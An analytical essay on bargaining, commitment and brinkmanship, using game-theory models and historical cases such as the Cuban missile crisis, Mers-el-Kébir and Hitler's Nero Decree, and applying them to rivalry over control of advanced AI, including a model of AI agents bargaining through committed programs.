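Most actors have no machine that could bind them, but they can behave as if they were bound, and a rival may be unable to tell the difference. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two bargainers who divide a prize. Each is probably rational but has a small chance of being a stubborn type who always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A stubborn type who demands 60% acts like someone with a d of 0.6. Rational bargainers can make the same demand and hope to pass for stubborn. Each then waits for the other to concede, while delay makes the prize worth less to both.

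In equilibrium, A concedes at a steady rate:

A's concession rate = B's discount rate × (1 − A's demand) / (A's demand + B's demand − 1)

Lecture notes by Levin (2006), also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, explain that this rate makes B indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If B concedes, it gets the share that A's demand leaves, so while it waits it loses value at a rate equal to its discount rate times that share. If A concedes first, B gets its whole demand instead, a gain equal to the sum of the two demands minus 1.

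Suppose both demand 60%, and the prize loses 10% of its value to each of them every month. Conceding gets a bargainer 0.4 of the prize, so each month of waiting loses 0.04. Winning is worth an extra 0.2. Each must therefore concede at a rate of 0.04 / 0.2, or 20% a month, and there is an even chance that one of them will give in within about seven weeks. If each has a 5% chance of being stubborn, every rational bargainer will have conceded after 15 months. If both are still holding out then, both are stubborn and will never agree, but the chance of that is only 0.25%.

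A rational bargainer gets 0.4 on average from this contest. An immediate even split would give each side 0.5, so together they lose a fifth of the prize by pretending. Yet neither gains by being the only one to stop. If A admits that it is rational, B has no reason to concede, and A has to settle for 0.4 straight away. A does no worse on average by continuing to pretend, and it gets 0.6 whenever B gives up first.

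A side gains much more from pretending to be stubborn when its reputation for stubbornness is slightly stronger than the other's. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that A is stubborn, while A thinks the chance that B is stubborn is only 1%. B would have to hold out for 23 months to convince A completely, while A would need only 15 months to convince B. Abreu and Gul show that the weaker side must then sometimes concede at the start, in this case with 80% probability. A's average payoff rises to 0.56, while B's stays at 0.4. But a side can weaken its position by demanding too much. If both have a 5% chance of being stubborn and A demands 80% while B demands 60%, A becomes the weaker side and has to concede at once 78% of the time. A still gets 0.4 on average, but B now gets 0.51.

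Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in a laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation* and found that participants did imitate the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced. The participants bargained over the terms of a split, and the bargainers in the model risk only delay or a permanent stalemate. A holdout who might wreck the prize at any moment would put more pressure on a rival, which is a form of brinkmanship.

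Some leaders have tried a cruder version of the pretence. Richard Nixon hoped that North Vietnam would think him unstable enough to use nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus argues that leaders bargain best when others think they hold extreme preferences about one dispute. Her later statistical work found that a general reputation for madness weakens deterrence and can either hurt or help leaders in crises. Seitz and Talmadge are more sceptical. In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), they argue that targets often miss the signal or don't believe it, and that those who do believe it doubt that a madman would keep his side of a bargain. In the bargaining model, a leader with extreme views on one issue might have a d of 0.6, so a rival can satisfy that leader with 60% of control. No share will satisfy a leader who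 seems to want destruction for its own sake, so the rival has no reason to concede anything.

### Races to commit

Both sides have a reason to hurry if the first to commit wins. Schelling imagines people bargaining by letter. Each letter binds its writer once signed but takes time to arrive, so two letters can cross in the post and leave both writers bound to incompatible demands. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't stop them from making their own. Kahn expected a similar race over doomsday machines. Each superpower would rush to publish a list of acts that would trigger its machine, and the first act on both lists would probably be the other side building a doomsday machine.

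Suppose A and B would split control evenly if neither committed, and each can lock in a demand of 60% before seeing what the other does. If only one of them locks in, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If both do, their demands add up to 120% and the result is destruction. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will lock in. Locking in is then worth 0.6(1 − p) + dp to A, and waiting is worth 0.5(1 − p) + 0.4p. For any d below 0.4, locking in is better when

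p < 0.1 / (0.5 − d).

| A's d | A should lock in if B's chance of doing so is below |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 50% |

If d is above 0.4, A should lock in even if B is certain to do the same. An actor that prefers destruction to losing will therefore commit much more readily than an ordinary one. Ordinary actors who judged each other accurately would seldom both lock in. But if each thought there was only a 1% chance that the other would lock in, both would do so and destroy the prize.

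*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) allows bargainers to misjudge each other. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource, each through a program it chooses. Time T is the first moment when both know which program the other has committed to. Before T, each agent can bind itself to limits on the program it will use, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing new abilities. After T, the programs send each other their demands and their plans in case bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each agent falls back on its outside option, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

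These programs can make conditional commitments. Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. A program that checks for a clash before committing to anything avoids the problem of the crossed letters. The danger is then in the period before T, when Bob might bind himself to a high demand while Alice still can't commit to the program she wants. She could close her information channel to show him that his commitment won't influence her, but he might do the same to her. Each would then be committing without knowing what the other had committed to, as with the letters.

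Earlier research on bargaining between programs usually assumed that both players choose at the same time. The 2026 model lets agents commit in stages as their abilities change. It doesn't require them to maximise expected utility, follow a particular decision theory or reach an equilibrium. It still makes large simplifications: there are only two agents, they have no private information, and every commitment is fully credible. So agents can't bluff, or carry out a threat to build a reputation with third parties. The post argues that private information and imperfect credibility wouldn't much change which remedies look most promising. One such remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how parties bargain without leaving any of them worse off. The post may be right, but bluffing and reputation probably have a large effect on how often bargaining fails, and the model doesn't estimate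 that effect.

A reader of the post suggested making clashes less than fatal. If two sides each demand 51%, each could commit to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which it falls short of 51% itself. If both did, each would end up with 47%. The same rule applied to two demands of 60% would leave each side with only 20%, so the losses are small when demands overlap slightly and very large when they overlap a lot. The rule also requires a prize that the parties can destroy piece by piece, and it isn't obvious how anyone would do that with control over AI.

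### Acquiring a taste for destruction

The ability to make binding commitments also makes many good agreements possible. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give the example of a driver who will make room for another driver only if that driver commits to moving on and not staying in the lane. They warn that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. An AI system that can bind itself to keep a treaty can probably also bind itself to carry out a threat.

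In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect groups with different values to gain enormously from trade once advanced AI can write and enforce contracts. For example, a group that wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way and one that wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings could both get nearly everything they want. But the same tools would make extortion easier. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he complies.

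MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that groups might "self-modify" to make such threats. In the 2026 bargaining model, a change in an agent's values is also a kind of commitment. An ordinary actor that made itself spiteful enough to raise its d from −4 to 0.6 would no longer need a doomsday machine. It would now want to carry out its threat, which would make the threat a warning in Schelling's sense. If that won it more control, others would have a reason to do the same.

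Some of these threats would fail, and their makers would then carry them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a few executed threats could destroy much of the value of the future if bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose a unit of suffering outweighs 50 units of happiness. If executed threats used 2% of all resources to create suffering, they would more than cancel out the good done with the other 98%. Successful extortion also does damage, because people with better values may be less willing to make threats and so lose resources to those who do.

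How bad executed threats would be depends on one's moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future remains likely despite some executed threats if there is a limit to how good the future can get, bad things don't weigh especially heavily, and good and bad count towards a single total. They say they have not studied threats in much depth and that little public research exists, partly because discussing threats could encourage them. They are unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

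There are also strategic reasons to doubt that many actors would change their own preferences in this way, because targets can make commitments too. Schelling describes a gunman with six bullets who is holding up twenty men. They could threaten to rush him, but he can deter them by visibly committing himself to shoot no matter what they threaten. If Bob were known to ignore extortion, Alice would gain nothing by acquiring a wish to hurt animals. But Bob's refusal is itself a commitment, and it leads to disaster if Alice has already made hers.

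An actor deciding whether to change its preferences still has its old ones, so with a d of −4, it should be as wary of raising its d to 0.6 as of locking in a 60% demand. If its rival has done the same, no deal is possible. The rival also has to be able to see the change. A government can hardly prove that its preferences have changed in this way. An AI developer might be able to, by retraining a model and letting the rival inspect it, but only if the rival had interpretability tools good enough to confirm the model's new preferences.

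## Brinkmanship: threatening a risk of disaster

Few actors can build a machine that would carry out a ruinous threat for them, but an actor without one can still threaten a chance of ruin. Brinkmanship means pressuring a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War, when neither superpower could credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy its own country.

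### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling explains brinkmanship by imagining two people in a small boat. If one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so hard that it may capsize whether he means it to or not, the other has a good reason to row.

Merely saying "I might do it" has no such effect, because the speaker still has the choice and the rival can guess that he will choose to live. In brinkmanship, part of the decision depends on something neither side controls, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstood manoeuvre. Schelling therefore pictures the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the rival roped to him. On a cliff edge, he could instead stand firmly and decide whether to jump.

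In Schelling's purest example, the threat comes from a box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would set off a world war. Its owner switches it on, convinces the Russians that he can't stop it until they meet his demands, and lets the wheel spin once a day. The daily chance of war has to be small because the box endangers both sides as soon as it is running, and it might go off while the rival is still complying. An ordinary threat is carried out only if the rival disobeys, so threatening more than necessary does no harm if the threat works.

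Threatening a small risk is also less dangerous if the threat turns out to be a mistake, perhaps because the rival cares more than expected or cannot restrain its own allies. Someone who has threatened certain war must then fight or lose credibility, but carrying out a threat of a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably not lead to war.

### The most risk an actor will run

Suppose B demands full control over AI, and A can either concede or hold on. If A holds on, disaster strikes with probability r, and otherwise B gives way. Conceding is worth L to A, the value of total loss. Holding on is worth (1 − r)W + rD, where W is the value of full control and D the value of destruction. A therefore holds on as long as r is no higher than its critical risk:

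critical risk = (W − L) / (W − D).

Powell (2003) derives the same formula in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* and calls the result a state's "resolve". On the common scale, where W is 1, L is 0 and D is d, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − d).

| A's d | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| −9 | 10% |
| −4 | 20% |
| −1 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 143% |

If Schelling's box had a 2% chance of going off each day, an actor with a d of −9 would enter a contest it knew it could win in five days, at a total risk of 9.6%, but not one that would take six days, at a total risk of 11.4%.

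A probability can't exceed 100%, so the 143% figure means that an actor with a d of 0.3 would hold on even if disaster were certain, because it values destruction at 0.3 and conceding at zero. Powell assumes that both states consider disaster worse than submission, so his theory doesn't cover this actor. B can raise the risk from 10% to 50% or 90% without making A surrender. If B's own d is −9, it has endangered itself for no gain. If the box runs at 2% a day and A refuses to concede, there is an even chance that both will be destroyed within five weeks.

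Pressure can still work on A if B offers A a share of control, x, which lowers A's critical risk to (1 − x) / (1 − d). If d is 0.3, A would accept half of control when holding out for everything carried a risk above 71%. At an offer of 0.3, the critical risk reaches 100%, and A would reject any smaller offer whatever the risk. A state that threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project, hoping that fear of escalation would make the rival give in, would face the same limit.

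### When neither side knows the other's limit

Powell argues that there would be no crises if both sides knew each other's critical risk. The side with the lower critical risk would know it would eventually back down, so it would do better to back down before creating any danger. A crisis starts when each side thinks the other will probably back down first.

In Powell's 2003 model, the risk of disaster rises as the crisis goes on, and each state decides how much risk to accept before quitting. He compares this to an auction in which the winner and the loser both pay the second-highest bid. If state A will accept a risk of up to 6% and state B only up to 4%, B quits at 4% and A wins, but both have run a 4% risk.

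States in the model quit well below their critical risk, which is the highest risk of disaster they would accept for certain victory. In one example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less. A state whose own critical risk is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because going further makes victory only somewhat more likely, and the extra danger outweighs that. A state also holds out longer if its rival believes it is resolute, and quits sooner if it believes its rival is resolute. The danger is greatest when it is unclear which side has more resolve.

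This suggests that better information makes crises safer, but Powell's earlier work gives a reason to doubt it. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell modeled states that bargain in turns and found that the more resolute state may lose and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. Whether information helps therefore depends on how a crisis unfolds, which the participants may not know.

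If B knew that A preferred destruction to losing, the balance of resolve would be clear and an ordinary B would give way at once. The danger arises when A has this preference but B thinks it unlikely. B then keeps raising the risk because it wrongly expects A to quit eventually.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of brinkmanship between nuclear powers. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis, drawing on histories of it. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of Washington and most large American cities. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to deter an American invasion of Cuba and gain prestige, and he planned to use the missiles as leverage over West Berlin. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.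 President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted a massive air strike, but on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

The blockade worked like rocking the boat. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but it brought armed and frightened men close together, and Kennedy could not control everything they did. On the day it took effect, he put the chance of war at 20%. Others say he later put it at between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the working groups, thought the chance was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because American nuclear superiority seemed to leave Khrushchev no choice but to retreat. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, and that junior staff had not known how much control the leaders were losing.

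If 0 stands for accepting the missiles and 1 for their removal, these estimates imply a minimum for Kennedy's d. A leader who knowingly runs a 20% risk of disaster must have a d of at least −4. The minimum is −2 for a one-in-three risk and −1 for an even chance. Kennedy's d may have been higher still, since the states in Powell's model quit well below their limits. But none of these estimates requires a positive d, which would mean that he preferred disaster to accepting the missiles. The estimate a leader gives afterwards also may not be the one he acted on.

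The danger peaked on Saturday 27 October. A Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 after a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American warships challenged a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew considered firing. In the usual account, three officers had to agree to fire and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's more recent version, which Dixit and colleagues summarise, American planes dropped flares near the surfaced submarine, and its captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered a dive and had the torpedo prepared. Arkhipov was still outside because a signals officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology and told the captain, who cancelled the order.

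By then Soviet leaders were looking for a way out. They had decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, and by 25 October they were willing to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. They also agreed to "look around" for something better. Khrushchev offered the no-invasion deal in a private letter on 26 October, then the next day publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy's advisers, who knew nothing of the Soviet discussions, took the second letter as a sign that hardliners were gaining power.

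Kennedy's brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador a reply that same Saturday. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would withdraw its missiles from Turkey after a few months, but the offer on Turkey would lapse if the Soviets made it public. The Soviets had 12 to 24 hours to answer. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete and the United States already wanted to replace them, though the Turkish government valued them for prestige. Khrushchev announced on Sunday morning that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. He seems to have decided before this offer reached him, so the secret concession on Turkey probably mattered less than the pledge not to invade and the growing danger.

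For such a deal to work, the danger has to end when the rival complies. Dixit and colleagues point out that if Soviet leaders had doubted Kennedy's ability to restrain his generals, they would have seen nothing to gain by giving in. They had some grounds for doubt. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, had sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turning points without Kennedy's knowledge, and he still wanted to attack Cuba after the crisis was over.

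Dixit and colleagues, unlike Powell, allow for actors who prefer destruction to losing. In their model, each side knows how bad a catastrophe would be for itself but not for its rival. On the common scale, d is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4.5 and 0.5, so one actor in ten has a positive d and never concedes. The risk of disaster rises from 1% on the first day to certainty on the thirteenth, when American invasion plans would have gone ahead. Those who most fear disaster concede first, so the proportion who will never concede grows. By the last two days, only actors with a d above −0.4 remain, and more than half of them will never concede.

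The cumulative risk of disaster in this model reaches nearly 60%. Dixit and colleagues stress that this figure depends on guesses about the daily risks and the proportion of actors who never concede. They conclude that both sides must have been very tough to last so long, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that neither side understood the risk until the near-collisions of the last two days.

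### Castro's letter and whose preferences counted

Of the leaders, Fidel Castro came closest to asking for destruction. In a letter of 26 October (*Fidel Castro's Letter*, in the Kennedy Library's collection), he told Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely an air strike. If the Americans instead invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, that would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution. Readers have generally taken this as a request for a nuclear strike on the United States.

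If total loss for Castro meant American occupation, the letter suggests a positive d, since a nuclear war would probably have destroyed Cuba too. But he also argued that the Soviet Union must never allow the Americans to launch the first nuclear strike after such an invasion. Someone who expects a nuclear war anyway may want to strike first even if they don't prefer destruction to defeat. The letter was also an attempt to influence an ally, so it may overstate how far Castro would have gone. It doesn't show that he preferred nuclear war to losing the missiles. He didn't ask for a nuclear strike in response to an air strike, and he wrote that he still hoped for peace.

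Castro's conduct is somewhat better evidence of his willingness to run risks. On 27 October he ordered Cuban anti-aircraft gunners to fire on all American planes over the island, and he refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. Schelling lists taking on headstrong allies among the ways to raise the risk of war, and Khrushchev had such an ally in Castro, though he had not meant to use him for that purpose.

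Even so, Castro had no say in the settlement. In his *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* of 28 October, Khrushchev (1962) told him that Kennedy had guaranteed not to invade, and left him to learn the text of the Soviet answer from the radio. Khrushchev also complained about the downing of the U-2, writing "Yesterday you shot down one such plane". Castro (1962) quoted that line in his *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev* when he explained his air-defence measures. According to the Center for Free Cuba's *OTD Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022), the intelligence analyst Brian Latell believes that Khrushchev held Castro personally responsible for the shooting for the rest of his life.

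Soviet troops held the missiles, so Castro could not carry out the threat himself, however high his d was, and could not veto the deal. Consulting him would have taken time that Khrushchev didn't think he had, and could have added a party with a high minimum acceptable share to a negotiation that was close to success. Castro's letter may also have made him look too dangerous to consult. Michelle Paranzino, a historian quoted by the Center for a Free Cuba, says the letter alarmed Khrushchev and spurred him to seek a settlement. It can't have been the original reason for seeking one, since Soviet leaders were ready to withdraw the day before Castro wrote it.

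The pledge did protect Castro against the invasion he had named as the occasion for a nuclear strike. If fear of occupation was his main motive, the superpowers had removed much of his reason to prefer destruction without including him in the negotiations. Apart from the two leaders, the people whose preferences mattered most were those who physically controlled the weapons. The officers on the submarine had no role in the diplomacy, but they could have ended it by using their weapons. Soviet leaders twice drafted orders allowing their commander in Cuba to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, but cancelled both before sending them.

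### Luck, choice and the lessons of survival

Accidents on their own rarely start wars. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that Schelling's theory treats escalation after an accident as automatic, when leaders can still decide how to respond. Kennedy, for example, did not order an immediate reprisal when the U-2 went down. In their account, the threat works because people under stress may overreact to an accident, lose their temper after a humiliation, or misread an unauthorized act by a subordinate on the other side. An ordinary leader might then choose destruction in anger and regret it if there were time. A rival would find it hard to tell this leader from one with a positive d, but a pause or an apology could calm the ordinary leader, while it would do little to change one with a positive d.

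Another objection is that brinkmanship models leave out military strength. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and Khrushchev may have retreated partly for that reason, though it is impossible to tell from the crisis alone how much military strength and the risk of escalation each contributed. Powell later revised his model to include a trade-off between power and risk, in which a challenger that brings more force to bear also makes escalation more likely.

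Many who have studied the Cuban Missile Crisis attribute its outcome to luck. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said both sides had "absolutely lucked out" (quoted in Hatfield 2013, *Luck in war*). The review *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that recent histories, including Plokhy's, tend to describe a near-catastrophe and a lucky draw where earlier ones saw an American victory. The accidents on 27 October support that view. However, *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) argues that nobody can put a number on a war that didn't happen, and that writers often cherry-pick the "just lucky" lesson to promote their own policies.

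Surviving a crisis once is poor evidence about how large the risk was. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of war was equally likely to have been 1% or 50%. Peace is about twice as likely in the first case, so after the crisis ends safely, the observer should still see about a one-in-three chance that the risk was 50%. Schelling made a similar point before the crisis, when he wrote that surviving one play of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game safe.

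Leaders who get through a crisis may still conclude that firmness works and that the other side will always back down. The secrecy of the Turkish concession made that mistake easier, because anyone who knew only the public terms would have thought that Khrushchev gave up his missiles just for a promise not to invade Cuba. Even an accurate account could mislead them, because Khrushchev wanted to avoid war and had a d low enough for Kennedy's pressure to work. His retreat doesn't show how an actor who prefers destruction to losing would respond.

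## Scorched earth in war: who destroyed the asset, and who refused

Scorched earth means destroying an asset so that a rival cannot use it. In the missile crisis, nobody carried out the final threat. Wartime demolitions are better evidence of what people do when it is time to act, because some people carried them out and others refused.

### Deterrence, denial and revenge

A defender may threaten to destroy an asset to deter an attacker who wants it. Switzerland did this in the Second World War by placing explosives in the Alpine rail tunnels that Germany and Italy used for freight, though it is hard to say how much this helped keep the Germans out. Once a side is retreating or beaten, it may destroy the asset to keep it from helping the enemy, as when Russian troops stripped the countryside ahead of Napoleon in 1812. It may also do so for revenge, to make the winner suffer, even without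 any military benefit.

A threat to destroy an asset is more believable if the defender wants to keep it from the enemy, because that reason remains after deterrence has failed. Such a threat is a warning in Schelling's sense, whereas a defender who would gain nothing from destruction by then is only making a threat, and may well prefer to leave the asset standing in the hope of getting it back.

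Deterrence also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the asset is worth V to the attacker, everything else it would gain by attacking is worth G, and the war costs C. If the defender will destroy the asset with probability s, attacking is worth G + (1 − s)V − C. The attacker holds back only when

s > (G + V − C) / V.

If V is 5, G is 1 and C is 3, the threat deters the attacker only if the defender is more than 60% likely to destroy the asset. If G is 4 instead, the attacker gains from attacking even if the asset is certain to be destroyed, so the threat cannot deter it.

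### Britain and the French fleet, July 1940

When France signed armistices with Germany and Italy in June 1940, most of its powerful fleet was intact. The terms required the French to gather their warships in port and disarm them under German or Italian control. Germany and Italy declared that they did not intend to use the ships in the war. The British did not believe them. They also thought the French could not resist a seizure, according to Varley (2024), in *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir*.

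Britain and France both preferred sinking the French ships to letting Germany have them. According to The National Interest's *When Winston Churchill Bombed France*, Admiral François Darlan, who commanded the French navy, told the head of the British navy on 18 June that he had ordered his admirals to scuttle their ships if the Germans tried to take them. On 24 June he secretly told the admirals to prepare for sabotage and, if the armistice authorities tried to take the ships out of French hands, to sail for the United States or scuttle them without waiting for further orders.

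The strongest French squadron lay at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, under Admiral Marcel Gensoul. On 3 July Vice-Admiral James Somerville arrived with a British fleet and a written ultimatum. The Admiralty's *Selected Bombardments (Mediterranean), 1940-1941* (1954), a naval staff history, reproduces its terms. Gensoul could join the British and fight on. He could sail to a British port with reduced crews, whom Britain would send home. Or he could take the ships to the French West Indies and disarm them there, or perhaps entrust them to the United States until the war ended. If he refused all three, he had to sink his ships within six hours or Somerville would use force.

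The British had one more deal in reserve. Somerville could let Gensoul disarm the ships where they lay if the work took no more than six hours, the British supervised it, and it put the ships out of service for at least a year. The Cabinet did not want to offer this, so Gensoul had to suggest it himself. He never did so in a form Somerville could accept, although he said he had begun sending men home. The two sides may therefore have missed a settlement both preferred to a battle because the British hid the least they would accept.

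Gensoul refused to meet Somerville's envoy, Captain Cedric Holland, until the afternoon, and answered him in pencilled notes. He wrote that no French ship would fall intact into German or Italian hands and that he would meet force with force. He told his superiors that the British wanted him to join them or sink his ships, and left out the option of sailing to the West Indies. Holland came aboard at 4.15 p.m. and thought that Gensoul was only then beginning to realise that the British might fire.

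Gensoul now showed Darlan's secret order to Holland. It already allowed for a voyage to the United States, so it came close to the third British offer. But Gensoul would sail only if the Germans or Italians threatened his ships, and the British wanted him to leave at once. He explained in his last note that the fleet had to observe the armistice because mainland France would bear the consequences of a breach. By then the British had intercepted a message ordering French naval forces across the Mediterranean to help him, and London told Somerville to settle the matter quickly.

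Somerville opened fire shortly before 6 p.m. The bombardment sank one battleship, damaged five other ships and killed 1,297 French servicemen. The *Strasbourg*, one of the two modern battle cruisers that most worried the British, escaped to Toulon.

Churchill told the Commons the next day that Gensoul had no doubt been obeying orders dictated by the Germans (Hansard 1940). The intercepted message suggests instead that the French Admiralty gave the orders and only informed the armistice commission. According to a summary by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, Philippe Lasterle examined whether Gensoul could have prevented the attack and concluded that Churchill had forced the decision. Churchill also wanted to convince the Americans that Britain would fight on, which Varley regards as the ultimate reason for the operation. A quiet settlement would have done less to convince them.

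### What would have made the promise believable

Suppose the ships were worth 1 to Britain if they stayed neutral, 0 in German hands, and 0.7 if the British destroyed them, after allowing for the damage to relations with France. If q is the probability that Germany would get the ships, trusting the French was worth 1 − q, and attacking was better if q exceeded 30%. The head of the navy, Sir Dudley Pound, advised against the operation on 24 June, and his staff expected it to turn French crews into enemies and prompt the Germans to seize the rest of the fleet. If those effects lowered the value of an attack to 0.3, q would have to exceed 70%. British ministers and admirals could therefore agree about Darlan's honesty and still disagree about whether to attack.

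Darlan's word could do little to lower q. *Credible Commitments* (Slantchev 2014) lists three ways to make a promise or threat credible, which are to reduce one's own freedom of action, change one's future payoffs, or manipulate risk. A promise to scuttle left the ships armed and within reach of the Axis, and it left the decision to people the Germans could pressure. The National Interest faults British naval officers for overlooking the possibility that Germany would blackmail the French into naval cooperation. An admiral who sincerely intended to scuttle in June might hesitate in August if the Germans threatened to punish French civilians for it.

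The French also had trouble proving that the commitment existed. Gensoul made Holland promise to keep the contents of Darlan's order secret, because the Germans or Italians would act immediately if they heard of it. So he showed it to the British only at the last moment, when they had no time to check whether his crews were ready to carry it out.

Disarmament would have been easier to verify, and the French squadron at Alexandria in Egypt accepted it. Its commander, Admiral Godfroy, received a similar ultimatum. London rejected a compromise and ordered the British commander, Admiral Cunningham, to make the French reduce their crews immediately, but Cunningham kept negotiating. News of Mers-el-Kébir nearly ended the talks, and Godfroy threatened to fight his way out. Cunningham then appealed directly to the French sailors, who pressed Godfroy until he agreed to discharge his fuel and make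 the ships unfit for combat. The British therefore didn't have to trust a promise about what he would do if the Germans came. But his ships lay beside a strong British fleet in a harbour that the British controlled, so Cunningham could take longer than Somerville.

### Toulon, November 1942

After the Allies landed in French North Africa in November 1942, Germany occupied the south of France. The French naval minister, Admiral Auphan, ordered the commanders at Toulon to keep foreign troops off their ships without bloodshed, and to scuttle the ships if that failed. German troops entered the town before dawn on 27 November. They got lost in the dockyard and reached the main gate an hour late, where French sentries delayed them a little longer by pretending to need paperwork. Admiral Jean de Laborde then ordered the fleet scuttled, and the French destroyed 77 vessels, including three battleships,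 seven cruisers and 15 destroyers.

This is good evidence that French officers had meant what they said in 1940, but it doesn't show that Britain could safely have relied on them. The commanders at Toulon had more than two weeks to prepare, and the Germans were late. The Admiralty history also lists French ships that Italian crews took over between June 1940 and September 1943, including two cruisers, ten destroyers and seven submarines.

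Laborde could have kept his ships from the Germans by sailing to North Africa. His crews had secretly saved enough fuel, but he would not join the Allies without a formal order from his government. Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French, criticised the admirals for not escaping. The French had also prepared to scuttle the ships if the Allies landed at Toulon. Someone who would sink his fleet rather than let either side have it is acting more on principle, here a mixture of obedience and national honour, than out of fear or hatred of one enemy.

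The likelihood of scuttling did not deter Hitler. He had little use for large warships, so V in the formula above was small for him, and he was satisfied that the Allies would not get them.

### Hitler's demolition order, March 1945

On 19 March 1945, with Soviet troops on the Oder and American troops across the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's transport and communications, its factories and supply depots, and anything else of value that the enemy could soon use. The order, which became known as the Nero Decree, assigned the army the task of destroying military and transport installations, and the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, the task of destroying industry.

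In writing, Hitler justified the destruction as a way to deny installations to the enemy. He argued that sparing them for Germany's later use was a mistake, since the enemy would leave nothing but scorched earth when it withdrew. The evidence for a darker motive comes largely from Albert Speer, the armaments minister. In a letter to Hitler ten days after the decree, Speer recalled him saying that if the war was lost the nation would perish too, and that there was no need to preserve what Germans would require for even the most primitive existence. Hitler may well have said this, since it fits his conduct, but Speer later had strong reason to stress the contrast between himself and Hitler.

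Hitler did not expect to survive the defeat, so he personally had almost nothing to lose from the destruction, and k in the formula for spite was close to zero for him. The mine managers and engineers who would have to carry out the order expected to survive and would need power, coal and bridges in the summer.

At the Nuremberg trials and in his memoirs, Speer presented himself as the man who had thwarted the decree. This is partly true. He had argued for months that Germans should "paralyse" factories by removing vital parts instead of blowing them up. He appealed to Hitler's optimism, arguing that if Germany was about to retake the territory, it would want the factories back. After the decree, he urged Gauleiters and generals not to comply. On 30 March he got Hitler to put the armaments ministry in charge of industrial demolitions and to accept paralysis as a substitute in most cases.

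But Speer told the story while he was on trial for his life, and later as an author with a reputation to protect. He had kept the German war effort going with forced labour. On 18 March, the day before the decree, he had written a memorandum calling for drastic measures to defend the Oder and the Rhine, arguing that holding out for a few more weeks might win the enemy's respect. That advice would have prolonged the destruction he later took credit for preventing. He may have wanted both to save German industry for the Germans and to secure a place for himself after the war, and either motive would have led him to do much the same thing.

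One minister could not have saved installations all over a collapsing country. Managers hid explosives, workers guarded their plants, and some officers and Gauleiters found reasons to delay, while the Allies often arrived before anyone had to decide. Others obeyed, and the army blew up many bridges. Refusal could be fatal. In the Bavarian mining town of Penzberg, Hans Rummer, whom the Nazis had removed as mayor in 1933, helped miners stop the demolition of their pit on 28 April. Soldiers and a Nazi squad killed him and 15 other townspeople, but the mine survived.

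Suppose a Gauleiter, a plant manager and a demolition squad all had to cooperate at each site, and each independently had a 70% chance of doing so. The order would succeed at only about a third of the sites, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34. However high Hitler's own d was, what Germany did depended on thousands of people whose d was lower. A rival who wants to predict whether a state will destroy an asset needs to know about the people who would carry out the order as well as the leader.

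### Kuwait's oil wells, 1991

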